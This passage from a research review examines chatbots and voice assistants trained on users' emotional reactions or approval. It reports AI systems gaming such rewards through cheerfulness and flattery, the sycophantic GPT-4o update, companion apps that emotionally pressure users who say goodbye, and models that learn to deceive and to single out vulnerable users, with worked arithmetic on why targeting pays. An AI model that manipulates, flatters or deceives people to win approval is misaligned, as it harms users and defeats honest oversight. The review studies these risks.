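A word that brings one extra point of reward becomes about 1.65 times as likely, relative to the alternatives. A word that the original model would almost never use there stays rare unless its estimated reward is enormous. The penalty therefore keeps the bot from drifting into nonsense. It does much less to prevent cheerfulness, because "I'm so happy" is normal English that the original model sometimes produced.

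### Broken questions and kind words

Ninety paid workers chatted with the new bots and rated them. Bots trained with the penalty got significantly better ratings than bots trained without it.

The simplest bot without the penalty learned to ask a question in every response, such as "where did you say to me?", and to keep writing until it reached the limit of 30 words or word fragments. Asking a question was an easy way to earn reward because it did not depend on the user.

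The bots with the penalty wrote more realistic English. Jaques and colleagues also report that all the models trained on users' reactions came to use more cheerful and supportive language. They think this is because such language had drawn positive replies in the stored conversations. To measure the change, they counted phrases such as "glad", "happy" and "you're not alone". They chose these phrases after noticing the new tone, so they may have picked ones that the bots used especially often.

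The researchers also trained separate bots on one measure at a time. The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of them. It was not rewarded for staying on topic or asking questions, so it is the clearest case of a bot learning a warm manner from a reward for users' reactions. The stored conversations may have contained plenty of friendly remarks but few jokes to learn from, since the bots in them were poor talkers and probably said little that was funny on purpose. That could explain why the bot learned to be friendly rather than to tell jokes.

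The new manner did not clearly improve users' reactions. With new users, the laughter bot's combined score for positive reactions was about average. The bot rewarded for users' sentiment did draw more positive replies, and it got the highest quality rating of the bots trained on a single measure. An agent can therefore learn an expressive habit from old data whether or not the habit works on new users.

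### One conversation

A published conversation with one of the bots trained with the penalty begins with the user asking what's up. The bot says it isn't sure, but that it is glad to see the user and "so happy that you're not alone". The user thanks it and calls this very nice. The bot then apologises for no apparent reason and says it is glad to see what the user thinks. The user tells it not to be sorry, because "you did a good job".

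The bot does not answer the question, and its apology makes little sense as a response to thanks. Yet both of the user's replies are warm, and sentiment software would score them well. The first follows a friendly greeting, and the second follows an apology, which people commonly answer with reassurance. Because the bot gives the user no information or other help, its wording is the most likely cause of both replies.

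Even the bot without the penalty strings together fragments such as "you are so good for you" in its sample conversation and gets the reply "thanks, i appreciate that". A garbled compliment seems to have been enough to earn thanks. These are only two conversations, which the researchers chose as illustrations, but they show that a message can get a polite reply even if it makes little sense.

### More positive replies, lower ratings

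Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new testers. They changed the reward to combine eight of 30 possible measures, chosen because they tended to be higher for responses users had voted up than for those they had voted down. Users' sentiment and laughter now made up only 20% of the weight. Another 10% rewarded the bot's own positive sentiment, so a cheerful tone in bots trained on this mixture is not evidence that they discovered its effect on users.

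The bots each trained on a single measure are more informative. The table compares some of them with the mixed-reward bots and with the original model, which had learned to converse but had no reward training. One version of the mixed-reward bot used a standard rule for estimating future reward, and the other used a softer rule that is less prone to overestimates. The last column combines users' positive reactions into a standardised score with an average of 0.

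| Reward | Quality (out of 7) | Users' positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.65 | −0.04 |
| Mixture, standard rule | 2.23 | 0.10 |
| Mixture, softer rule | 1.98 | 0.25 |
| User's sentiment only | 2.60 | 0.05 |
| User's laughter only | 2.53 | 0.01 |
| User's votes only | 2.53 | −0.07 |
| Bot's own sentiment only | 1.90 | 0.14 |

The original model got better quality ratings than either mixed-reward bot but drew fewer positive reactions. Of the eight bots trained on a single measure, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment drew the most positive reactions and had the lowest quality rating.

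That bot also comes closest in these studies to measuring *b*, the effect of an agent's expression on people's reactions. Its training rewarded the bot's positive wording, regardless of how users replied, but their replies still became more positive. Since the bot's quality was lower, the task route should have lowered the score, so the increase probably came through its expression. However, training also changed other things about the bot, such as how much it repeated itself, so the measurement is not clean.

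Although it was trained to elicit positive reactions, the bot rewarded for users' sentiment drew fewer of them than the bot rewarded for its own sentiment. It may not have learned how effective cheerfulness is at drawing such reactions, because users' replies are a noisier signal than the bot's own words. Its quality rating was almost the same as the original model's, so rewarding a bot for users' cheerfulness need not make its conversations much worse.

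People rated the cheerful bot's empathy at 3.20, slightly above the original model's 3.08, but they rated the diversity of its conversation at 1.88, compared with 4.05 for the original. Jaques and colleagues found that all the reward-trained bots repeated themselves more than the original model, and suspect that the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. Repetition may therefore explain the low ratings better than cheerfulness does.

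### How strong the evidence is

About 40 people rated each bot in the second study, and the margins of error on quality are nearly half a point either way. If the ratings are independent, the gap between the original model and the softer mixed-reward bot is just significant (*p* ≈ .04), while the gap between the original model and the standard mixed-reward bot is not (*p* ≈ .20). The gap between the original model and the bot rewarded for its own sentiment is also significant (*p* ≈ .02), but singling out the worst of eight bots makes that gap look larger. The paper gives no margins of error for users' reactions, so the differences in the last column could partly be chance.

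However, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the same pattern appeared with a second original model. That model scored 3.11 for quality, while the two corresponding bots trained from it scored 2.38 and 2.33 and drew slightly more positive reactions. The 2019 paper also reported in a footnote that reward training increased users' positive reactions but did not improve quality ratings.

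The researchers' own choices also affected how the bots behaved. In 2020 they chatted with three saved versions of each bot and kept the best, and they adjusted the weights of the mixed reward in the same way. If they preferred friendly versions, some of the bots' friendliness came from these choices rather than from the training.

Finally, the models were weak. The second study's main model had 76.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and even without reward training it scored below the middle of the quality scale. A bot that can't give useful answers has little chance of pleasing users with them, so being nice may be its best option. A more capable model has more ways to please people through its work, but it is also much more skilled at being warm, as experiments with current language models show.

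### Thanks or happiness

The users' replies in the sample conversations look like courtesy. People usually say thank you when they hear that somebody is glad to see them, and can do so without feeling happier. Contagion is also possible, since a friendly message may cheer someone up, but neither study included questions about users' mood.

Some of the laughter could also have been at the bots' odd replies. But in the ten best conversations with each type of bot in the 2019 study, only bots trained with the penalty drew any laughter. If absurdity had been the main cause, the bots that wrote broken English should have drawn more of it.

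### A week on Facebook

Users can catch a chatbot's cheer only if written words can spread emotion without a face or voice. In the largest experiment on this, which used posts by people, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* describes how Facebook hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

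| Change to the feed | Positive words in users' posts | Negative words in users' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

The largest change was one fewer positive word in every thousand that users wrote, an effect size a tenth of what psychologists call small. The researchers say that their change to people's feeds was slight, that many other things affect mood, and that tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size. Having millions of users would also help a learner detect such effects.

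Galen Panger of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that hiding positive posts makes negative ones a larger share of what remains. Before the experiment, 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. If Facebook hid half of the positive posts, and no post was both positive and negative, the negative share would rise to about 29%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing fewer positive posts from that of seeing a larger share of negative ones. Panger also argued that it doesn't rule out mimicry or conformity, in which people match the tone around them without any change in mood.

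Counting emotion words is a doubtful way to measure mood. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. Their answers and the emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. Human judges who rated how emotional the posts were did much better at telling how the participants felt.

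These objections count against contagion more than against the expression route, which only requires users to match the bot's wording. The Facebook experiment did not include a machine that addressed one person directly and got a reply.

The experiment also caused an outcry over consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma defended the journal's decision to publish the study but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its research ethics programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

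Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, also found that emotional wording spread between friends, using rain as a natural experiment instead of altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was not raining. This makes it less likely that the friends merely had something in common that day, though the study again measured what people wrote rather than how they felt.

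### When the writer is a chatbot

An older experiment, described in *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014), varied a chatbot's tone directly. In it, 91 people chatted for seven minutes each with a positive, a neutral and a negative version of the same bot, in varying order. The participants knew they were talking to a machine. They used more positive words and emoticons with the positive version than with the negative one. They also reported changes in their mood that matched the bot's tone, and these were the largest effects in the questionnaire.

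This is better evidence for contagion than the users' replies in the two reward studies, because people said their feelings had changed. But the bots differed in more than tone. The positive one cooperated and looked for things in common with the user, while the negative one picked arguments. Being argued with is unpleasant even without contagion, so it could explain some of the change in feelings.

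Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, studied GPT-4, a far more fluent bot. In late 2023 and early 2024, 334 people had three short conversations with it about topics such as gratitude, regret and depression. The bot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases. From one message to the next, the bot's sentiment and the user's predicted each other equally strongly (a coefficient of 0.35 in each direction). People reported being happier after these conversations than a separate group did after writing alone about the same topics, especially when the topic was sad.

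Heffner and colleagues conclude that users gradually adopted the bot's positive tone, but this happened only on negative topics. On positive topics, users' messages became slightly less positive, although the bot stayed just as cheerful. Both changes may partly be a return to normal, since a person who has just described the worst or best time of their life will probably write something milder next. The change was larger on negative topics, so the bot may well have added to it, but the researchers did not vary the bot's tone and can't say how much. If the bot did add to it, a chatbot trained on users' cheerfulness would have the most to gain from being cheerful when its user is unhappy.

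Users often influence a chatbot's tone, rather than the other way round. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chatbot conversations that users had shared on Reddit. The bots closely matched their users' emotions, but for seven of the eight emotions studied, users were usually the first to express them strongly. People tend to share short and sensational excerpts, so these may not be typical conversations. Still, the finding points to a problem for any system that learns from stored chats. If happy users make a bot sound happy, cheerful user messages will appear alongside cheerful replies even when the bot's tone has no effect on users. The 2019 and 2020 studies partly avoided this problem because their bots were tested on new people.

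Cheerful replies don't suit everyone, either. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) is a study of a chatbot that replies to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Unhappy users often became more positive after an upbeat reply, but some users who had started out happy became angry or frustrated, even when the bot's tone was supportive.

An agent's character may also affect how positive users' language is. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), people discussed sustainability with several artificial characters. A talking beluga whale and a plain text chatbot had almost equal positivity scores for their language, 0.727 and 0.729, but users' language averaged 0.403 with the whale and 0.223 with the chatbot. The comparison is only descriptive, and the two differed in several ways, but it suggests that a reward based on users' wording can rise for reasons that an analysis of the agent's wording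 would miss.

### Training for a chosen emotion

The same method can train a bot to draw out unpleasant emotions. Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, rewarded a chatbot when its partner's reply came close to a chosen emotion, such as joy, sadness or anxiety. During training, other chatbots stood in for human partners. A second reward favoured responses to which an ordinary language model assigned a high probability, which has much the same effect as the KL penalty.

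When the target was anxiety, the gap between the partners' replies and the target shrank by more than half. The researchers also rewarded the bot for getting longer replies. One partner's average reply grew from about 4 words to 10, but the bot's sentences became strange despite the second reward.

Su and colleagues then had 19 people, mostly students, write replies to short exchanges that included the trained bots' messages. They report that the bots influenced people's replies "to a certain extent". The test was small, and nobody held a full conversation with the bots, but it indicates that some of the influence a bot learns to have on simulated partners carries over to people. Developers would then not need to collect thousands of human reactions before training a bot.

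## Language models rewarded for users' emotions and approval

Since 2025, researchers have trained much larger language models on emotional reactions simulated by a second language model. The second model plays a user, answering each message and reporting how that person would feel. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid growth since 2025 in text simulations for AI agents, including simulations of users. Companies can also train on the reactions of real users, as OpenAI did before it withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

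### A score that moves with every reply

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B to comfort people. It is roughly a hundred times the size of the main chatbot in the 2020 study. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. Each user had a character, a problem to talk about and a hidden wish, such as wanting advice or wanting someone to listen. After every reply, the simulated user went through four steps:

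1. It wrote down what the reply was trying to express and whether this suited the user's wish.
2. It described the user's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
3. It raised or lowered an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. It wrote the user's next message in a mood that matched the new score.

The reward was the final score divided by 100. If a user starts at 50 and three replies change the score by +6, −2 and +8, the final score is 62 and the reward is 0.62.

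Before training, the model averaged 13.3 points on the test scenarios, and 76% of its conversations ended below 10. The best trained version averaged 79.2, and only 9% of its conversations ended below 10. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed (77.8 before training and 76.6 after). But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to rather than what people do.

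The model's style also shifted toward empathy. A language model rated the style on a scale from −5 for solving problems to +5 for empathy, and the best version's score rose from well below zero to above 4. It praised users much more, and its use of deeper forms of empathy rose more than eightfold. Advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare.

### Empathy or easy points

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned genuine empathy. They checked whether it was earning points just by writing longer replies and found that it wasn't. But it could have used other shortcuts, such as complimenting the user, which doesn't require a long reply.

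The hidden wishes are another reason for doubt. Half of the 500 simulated users in training wanted advice, analysis or help in reflecting on what had happened. If the score had depended closely on those wishes, advice and analysis should have become common, but they didn't. One reason may be that, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the standard simulated user could respond well to general encouragement that did not address its wish. Such encouragement is an expression route, because it raises the score without giving users what they wanted. The evidence is indirect, though, since a language model sorted the replies into categories and may have counted some help with reflection as empathy.

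Versions of the model that did not write out their reasoning before replying tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Jaques and colleagues had also counted the second phrase in their 2019 chatbots. The versions without written reasoning still scored 61.7 and 68.3, far above the untrained model. However, one of them also got the highest rating for practical solutions, so stock phrases can't explain the whole gain.

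Two other results suggest that the model learned more than a warm tone. Early in training, nearly all of its strategies, including praise and empathy, lowered the score, so kind words alone were not enough. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user that warmed up only when a reply addressed its wish. Models trained on the easygoing users scored higher with the strict ones (59.6 for the best version) than models trained on the strict ones did (44.7).

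During training, the model was also instructed to improve its friend's mood and keep the conversation warm. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for emotion can make a model much better at pleasing a simulated user, but not that, without those instructions, the model would have discovered that warmth helps.

### Comparing alternative replies

The mood at the end of a conversation depends partly on the mood at the start. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, remove much of this noise. Their system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. During training it writes several alternative replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Each reply then earns:

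reward = (its emotion value − average of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

If four replies get values of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the best reply scores about 1.41, the worst about −1.41 and the other two 0. If all the replies get the same reaction, they have no effect on training.

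Every alternative follows the same conversation, so the user's earlier mood cancels out, leaving only the effect of the reply's content and tone. Like a more accurate smile detector, the method reduces the noise but does not remove *b*, the effect of the agent's expression. If two replies contain the same information but one is friendlier, the comparison directly measures how much the friendliness changes the reward. LUSTER can use this difference because it chooses a tone for every reply: neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative.

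Feng and colleagues trained versions of the system on emotion alone, on task success alone and on both. They did this with two underlying language models, Llama and Phi, and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each version. Sentiment is the average emotion value over a conversation.

| Reward | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
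| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, the reward for emotion produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. The system also left out or invented details more often (2.19% against 1.50% without a reward). The expression route predicts this combination of better mood and worse work. With Phi, the same reward improved both mood and task success. Feng and colleagues suspect that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Because the emotion score can rise whether the work gets better or worse, designers have to measure the work separately.

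Paid volunteers then tried the Llama system trained on both rewards and a version with no emotion features. They rated their mood at 4.22 out of 5 with the first and 4.05 with the second, and said the system had given them everything they needed in 91% and 88% of cases. With just under 100 ratings for each system, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. The system trained on both rewards asked more clarifying questions, which is useful, and ended 22% of conversations warmly, compared with 10% for the other. The warm endings may have pleased people, but people who were already pleased may also have prompted them by saying thank you. No volunteers tried the version rewarded only for emotion.

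### A simulated user that is harder to charm

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to limit how much a model could gain through charm. Its simulated user keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for trust. Under its instructions, "a single nice line should not cause large drops in anger". A token gesture should move a score by only 1 or 2 points, and a reply that deals with the user's concern should move it by 3 to 5. Larger improvements normally require several good replies in a row. Pleasantries have less effect when the user is angry, and a strategy loses its effect after the second or third use.

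These rules reduce the reward a model can earn through kind words but don't eliminate it. Training favours higher-scoring replies, so even one extra point for a kind word encourages the model to add it. Kind words can also be added to a useful answer with almost no downside. The rule against repetition may limit this behaviour more than the small point values do, since it removes the reward for repeating the same kind phrase eight times. However, a fluent model can get around the rule by writing eight different phrases.

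The final score runs from −100 to 100 and compares the user's state with good and bad endings defined for each scenario. Training raised the model Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. Much of this gain depended on crediting individual replies for the changes in the user's state that followed them. Without that feedback, the trained model reached only −4.9.

When a different language model played the users, the trained model scored +16.6, so most of the improvement carried over. The score fell most in scenes about comforting someone or building rapport, and less when the model had to repair a mistake or refuse a demand. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the two simulators score warmth differently, while an apology or a refusal is more concrete. Some of the warmth the model learned may therefore have suited only the simulator used in training.

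In one example, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. The untrained model repeats the rule until the customer is furious. The trained model asks what went wrong, then promises a credit and says it will request a fix for the missing feature. This is better service if the company can keep those promises. But the score depends on the simulated customer's anger and trust, so promises the company can't keep could be rewarded just as much.

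### Whether a simulated user can catch a mood

A simulated user's emotion is a number that a language model generates. Because the simulated user has no face, it can't copy a smile. It can only imitate emotional contagion, by reporting the change in feeling that the model predicts a person would have. The instructions in RLVER and EIBench also push it towards something closer to social appraisal, because they instruct the model to consider what a reply means for the user's wishes or needs before changing the score.

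One way to test whether the simulator simply adopts the other speaker's tone would be to show it two replies with the same content, one cheerful and one flat, and compare the scores. None of the three papers reports such a test. The closest evidence comes from early in RLVER's training, when the model's praise and empathy lowered the score, which counts against such a tendency.

If simulated users respond less to tone than people do, training on them will understate how much an agent could gain from its tone. A result from EIBench hints at this. Zhu and colleagues had people play the users in 4,416 comparisons between 15 existing models. The people ranked two of Google's Gemini models higher than the simulators did, apparently because Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together". A model that later learned from real users could find that such phrases earn more reward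 from them than from simulated users. Simulated users could also respond to warmth more than people do, and training on them would then make a model warmer than people like.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users, whose feedback stood in for signals such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to game the feedback in extreme ways, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while treating everyone else properly.

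A model can gain more approval by manipulating only vulnerable users than by manipulating everyone. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points with them but lowers it by 10 with everyone else. If the model uses the tactic on all users, the average chance changes by 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 10 = −8.8 points, so training will discourage it. If the model uses it only on vulnerable users, the average rises by 1 point. A tester who samples conversations at random would then see the tactic in only one out of fifty.

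The same reasoning applies to smiles and cheerful wording. Even if *b* is zero or negative on average, it can be positive for some people, and an agent that can identify those people has a reason to use smiles and cheerful wording only with them. Williams and Carroll showed that an agent can learn through training to find a vulnerable minority, but they used simulated users, so their result doesn't show how large that minority is among real people.

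### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. According to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, the company thought changes involving memory and fresher data could also have contributed to the sycophancy. It has not published an experiment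 that separates the effects of these changes.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead with the model even though some testers found it slightly "off", because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. If users like flattery, their approval will favour a flattering model both in training and in the A/B tests that are supposed to catch the problem.

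OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT‑4o and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Hibbard had proposed a similar remedy in 2006. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but not flattery that they keep enjoying.

Users give a thumbs-up deliberately, so this case did not involve learning from implicit reactions. But it shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, and that a company with ample resources for testing can miss it.

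### How flattery differs from contagion

Flattery, like a robot's smile, can raise the reward without improving the work. A chatbot can give the same mediocre feedback on an essay with or without telling the writer how talented they are. If the version with the compliment gets more approval, the extra reward came from the flattery rather than from better feedback.

Flattery works differently from emotional contagion. A person can catch an agent's emotion without believing anything in particular, but flattery depends on telling people something pleasant about themselves, which a machine can do in a flat tone. Users may also approve of a response that doesn't make them happier. A user who is furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that shares the outrage and be annoyed by a cheerful one. A model trained on approval can therefore end up fuelling anger, which a model trained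 on smiles would have less reason to do.

Flattery can also do harm that a smile can't, because people may act on what they are told. RLVER's training included 66 simulated users who wanted to hear that they were not at fault. The model's task was to agree with them, and the emotion score did not separately measure whether agreeing was fair. A real person given the same reassurance may return to the argument more certain of being right.

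A test for contagion would vary the agent's tone and keep its claims the same, so it would miss a model that flatters in plain language.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Rewarding longer conversations can favour messages that people dislike. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to write the user's side of conversations with six companion apps, and sent each app 200 goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies emotionally pressured the user to stay, for instance by suggesting that the companion would suffer. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

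The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app (0–100) | Would criticise it (0–100) |
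|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |
| Grabs the user's arm (described in words) | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |

The begging reply drew four times as many messages as a neutral farewell, but it also made people much more willing to give up the app. An agent rewarded for the number of messages, as the 2019 chatbots partly were, would learn to beg. The most effective reply worked by making people curious. Hardly anyone resented it, so a company that watched for complaints would notice the begging long before it noticed this reply.

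In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teasing reply made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five manipulative replies. About three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too".

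This is some of the clearest evidence that people are polite to machines, even one they are trying to leave. After the begging reply, 54% of those who kept writing were polite and only 21% pushed back, so software that rewards cheerful wording could count many of these conversations as successes.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies came from training, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of fine-tuning, and the study therefore does not show that the apps learned them from a reward. But the five apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their owners gain when people stay longer.

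## Voice assistants that learn from the listener's voice

At least one company has advertised a product that learns from users' reactions, though the companion apps may never have been trained on how users reacted to their goodbyes. Hume AI, a New York start-up, released its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) in March 2024. EVI talks with people aloud, and other companies can build it into their own products. Hume AI says on an undated product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

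An assistant rewarded when the listener sounds happy could earn more reward by sounding more cheerful itself, if people tend to answer a cheerful voice cheerfully.

### What EVI measures and what it can change

According to Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors, EVI evaluates the tune, rhythm and timbre of the user's speech as well as the words. Hume AI also sells such measurements separately. Its current documentation, *Expression Measurement*, describes scoring each short stretch of speech on items from a list of 413 expressions and 190 attributes of the voice.

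These scores describe how a person sounds, which may not be how they feel. Alan Cowen, the psychologist who founded the company, said on the podcast thoughtbot's *Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots* that such models learn to predict the emotions people attribute to themselves or to others. A high score for joy therefore means people would probably describe the voice as joyful. Hume AI's *About the Science* warns that expressions "aren't direct windows into the human mind".

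EVI can change its tone, emphasis, accent and speaking style. Hume AI says EVI adapts its tone to the user's measured expression and to the topic of conversation. A separate language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can write the words, which EVI then reads "as an actor would read lines". EVI then controls only the delivery. If a brighter delivery made users sound happier, the whole gain would come from how EVI spoke, because the words would be the same.

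In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen reports the developer's own tests of a version announced in May 2025. Participants asked EVI 3 and three competitors to speak in 30 emotions and styles, such as proud, bored or like a pirate, and EVI 3 got the best ratings. In another test, participants acted out one of nine emotions while asking each system the same question, and rated EVI 3 better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at recognising eight of the nine. The tests suggest that EVI 3 can detect and produce emotion in speech, though acted emotions are probably easier to recognise than those in an ordinary phone call.

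### What the company rewards

Hume AI calls its training method "reinforcement learning from human expression". Contrary Research says it adjusts the system's output towards "the preferred qualities of any human voice". Cowen says much the same about EVI 3, but does not explain whose preferences count or how the company measures them.

The phrase could describe two different rewards. Listeners may have rated recordings of voices, which would make the reward deliberate feedback, like a thumbs-up. Or software may have scored how people sounded when they replied, in which case the reward was based on an implicit reaction and a cheerful voice could have raised it.

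In 2024, Cowen seemed to mean the second. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* quotes him criticising AI systems guided by "superficial human ratings and instructions". He said Hume AI was building AI that learns "directly from proxies of human happiness" and updates what it has learned with every new person it talks to.

EVI's ability to adapt during a conversation doesn't show that it learned from such a reward. It might speak softly to an upset caller because people in its training recordings did so, whether or not their callers calmed down. Recordings of EVI's own conversations would have the same drawback as the companion chatbot screenshots, since EVI may sound cheerful only because the user does.

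| Claim about EVI | Public support |
|---|---|
| It recognises emotion in a voice | Company test with nine acted emotions |
| It can speak with different emotions | Company test with 30 emotions and styles |
| Reinforcement learning improved its voice | Stated by Cowen, without details of the reward |
| It learns from users' reactions to make them happier | Stated in advertising, without a method or results |

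Cowen also compared EVI 3 with GPT-4o in conversations lasting one to three minutes. Participants tried to get each system to say something interesting, then rated it on seven qualities, including empathy, amusement and response speed. EVI 3 scored higher on all seven. But the ratings don't show whether people sounded happier by the end, or whether EVI 3 had become more cheerful because earlier users had responded well to cheerfulness.

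### Hume AI in 2026

Hume AI has since changed direction, and its *About* page now describes the business as "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". Cowen left for Google in January 2026 as part of a technology licensing agreement, and Andrew Ettinger became chief executive, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026). eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that several engineers went with Cowen to Google DeepMind.

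Much of this work uses the kind of ratings that Cowen criticised in 2024. Through Hume AI's *Human Feedback API*, a developer can pay people to rate recordings, compare voices or answer questions about an assistant after talking to it. They can rate qualities such as likability, emotional expression and helpfulness. An assistant trained on these deliberate judgements would not be learning from implicit reactions, but it could still learn to sound warmer, particularly if the developer asks raters how likable the voice is.

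Hume AI also sells automated judgements of audio. Its home page, *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*, gives an example in which a caller asks urgently about a late order. The assistant correctly answers that the order will ship on Friday but does not acknowledge the urgency. The automated judge gives the assistant 84% and people give it 79%, and the suggested improvement is to "acknowledge first".

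That is probably good advice, since a worried customer may want to know that the assistant has understood. But adding an acknowledgement could raise the score without making the order ship any sooner. A designer who followed the advice would add the acknowledgement on purpose, whereas an assistant trained on the score could learn to add it by trial and error.

Automated judges may also be less reliable on tone than on more clear-cut qualities of speech. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, about a Hume AI benchmark, reports that leading speech models agreed most with trained human raters on questions with clear answers, such as whether the pronunciation was right.

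### Whether a voice can pass on a mood

None of this would help an assistant raise its reward unless its voice affected how people sound. In the classic experiment on the subject, *Mood Contagion* (2000), Roland Neumann and Fritz Strack played people an emotionally neutral text read by a human in a slightly happy or slightly sad voice. Although the listeners expected a test of how well they had understood the text, their moods shifted towards the reader's.

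Neumann and Strack also asked some participants to repeat the text aloud, and these participants spontaneously imitated the reader's tone. This imitation may matter more for a voice assistant than the change in mood, because a microphone picks up tone directly.

The listeners were concentrating on the text, which makes the result more relevant to assistants than many experiments with faces. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, a smile generally affected people less when they had a decision to make. Neumann and Strack's result suggests that concentrating on a task doesn't always prevent contagion, although following a text is different from making a decision.

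A voice can also make people move their faces. Smiling while speaking stretches the lips and changes the sound of the voice. Pablo Arias, Pascal Belin and Jean-Julien Aucouturier built software that adds this change to recorded sentences. In *Auditory smiles trigger unconscious facial imitation* (2018), they report that listeners' cheek muscles followed the smiles they heard, even when listeners did not consciously notice them.

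A speech generator could make the same change to every sentence it speaks. But a slight movement of the listener's cheek is silent and may be over before the listener replies. A camera might detect it, but an assistant with only a microphone would gain nothing unless the smile lasted long enough to change the sound of the reply.

### A month with ChatGPT's voices

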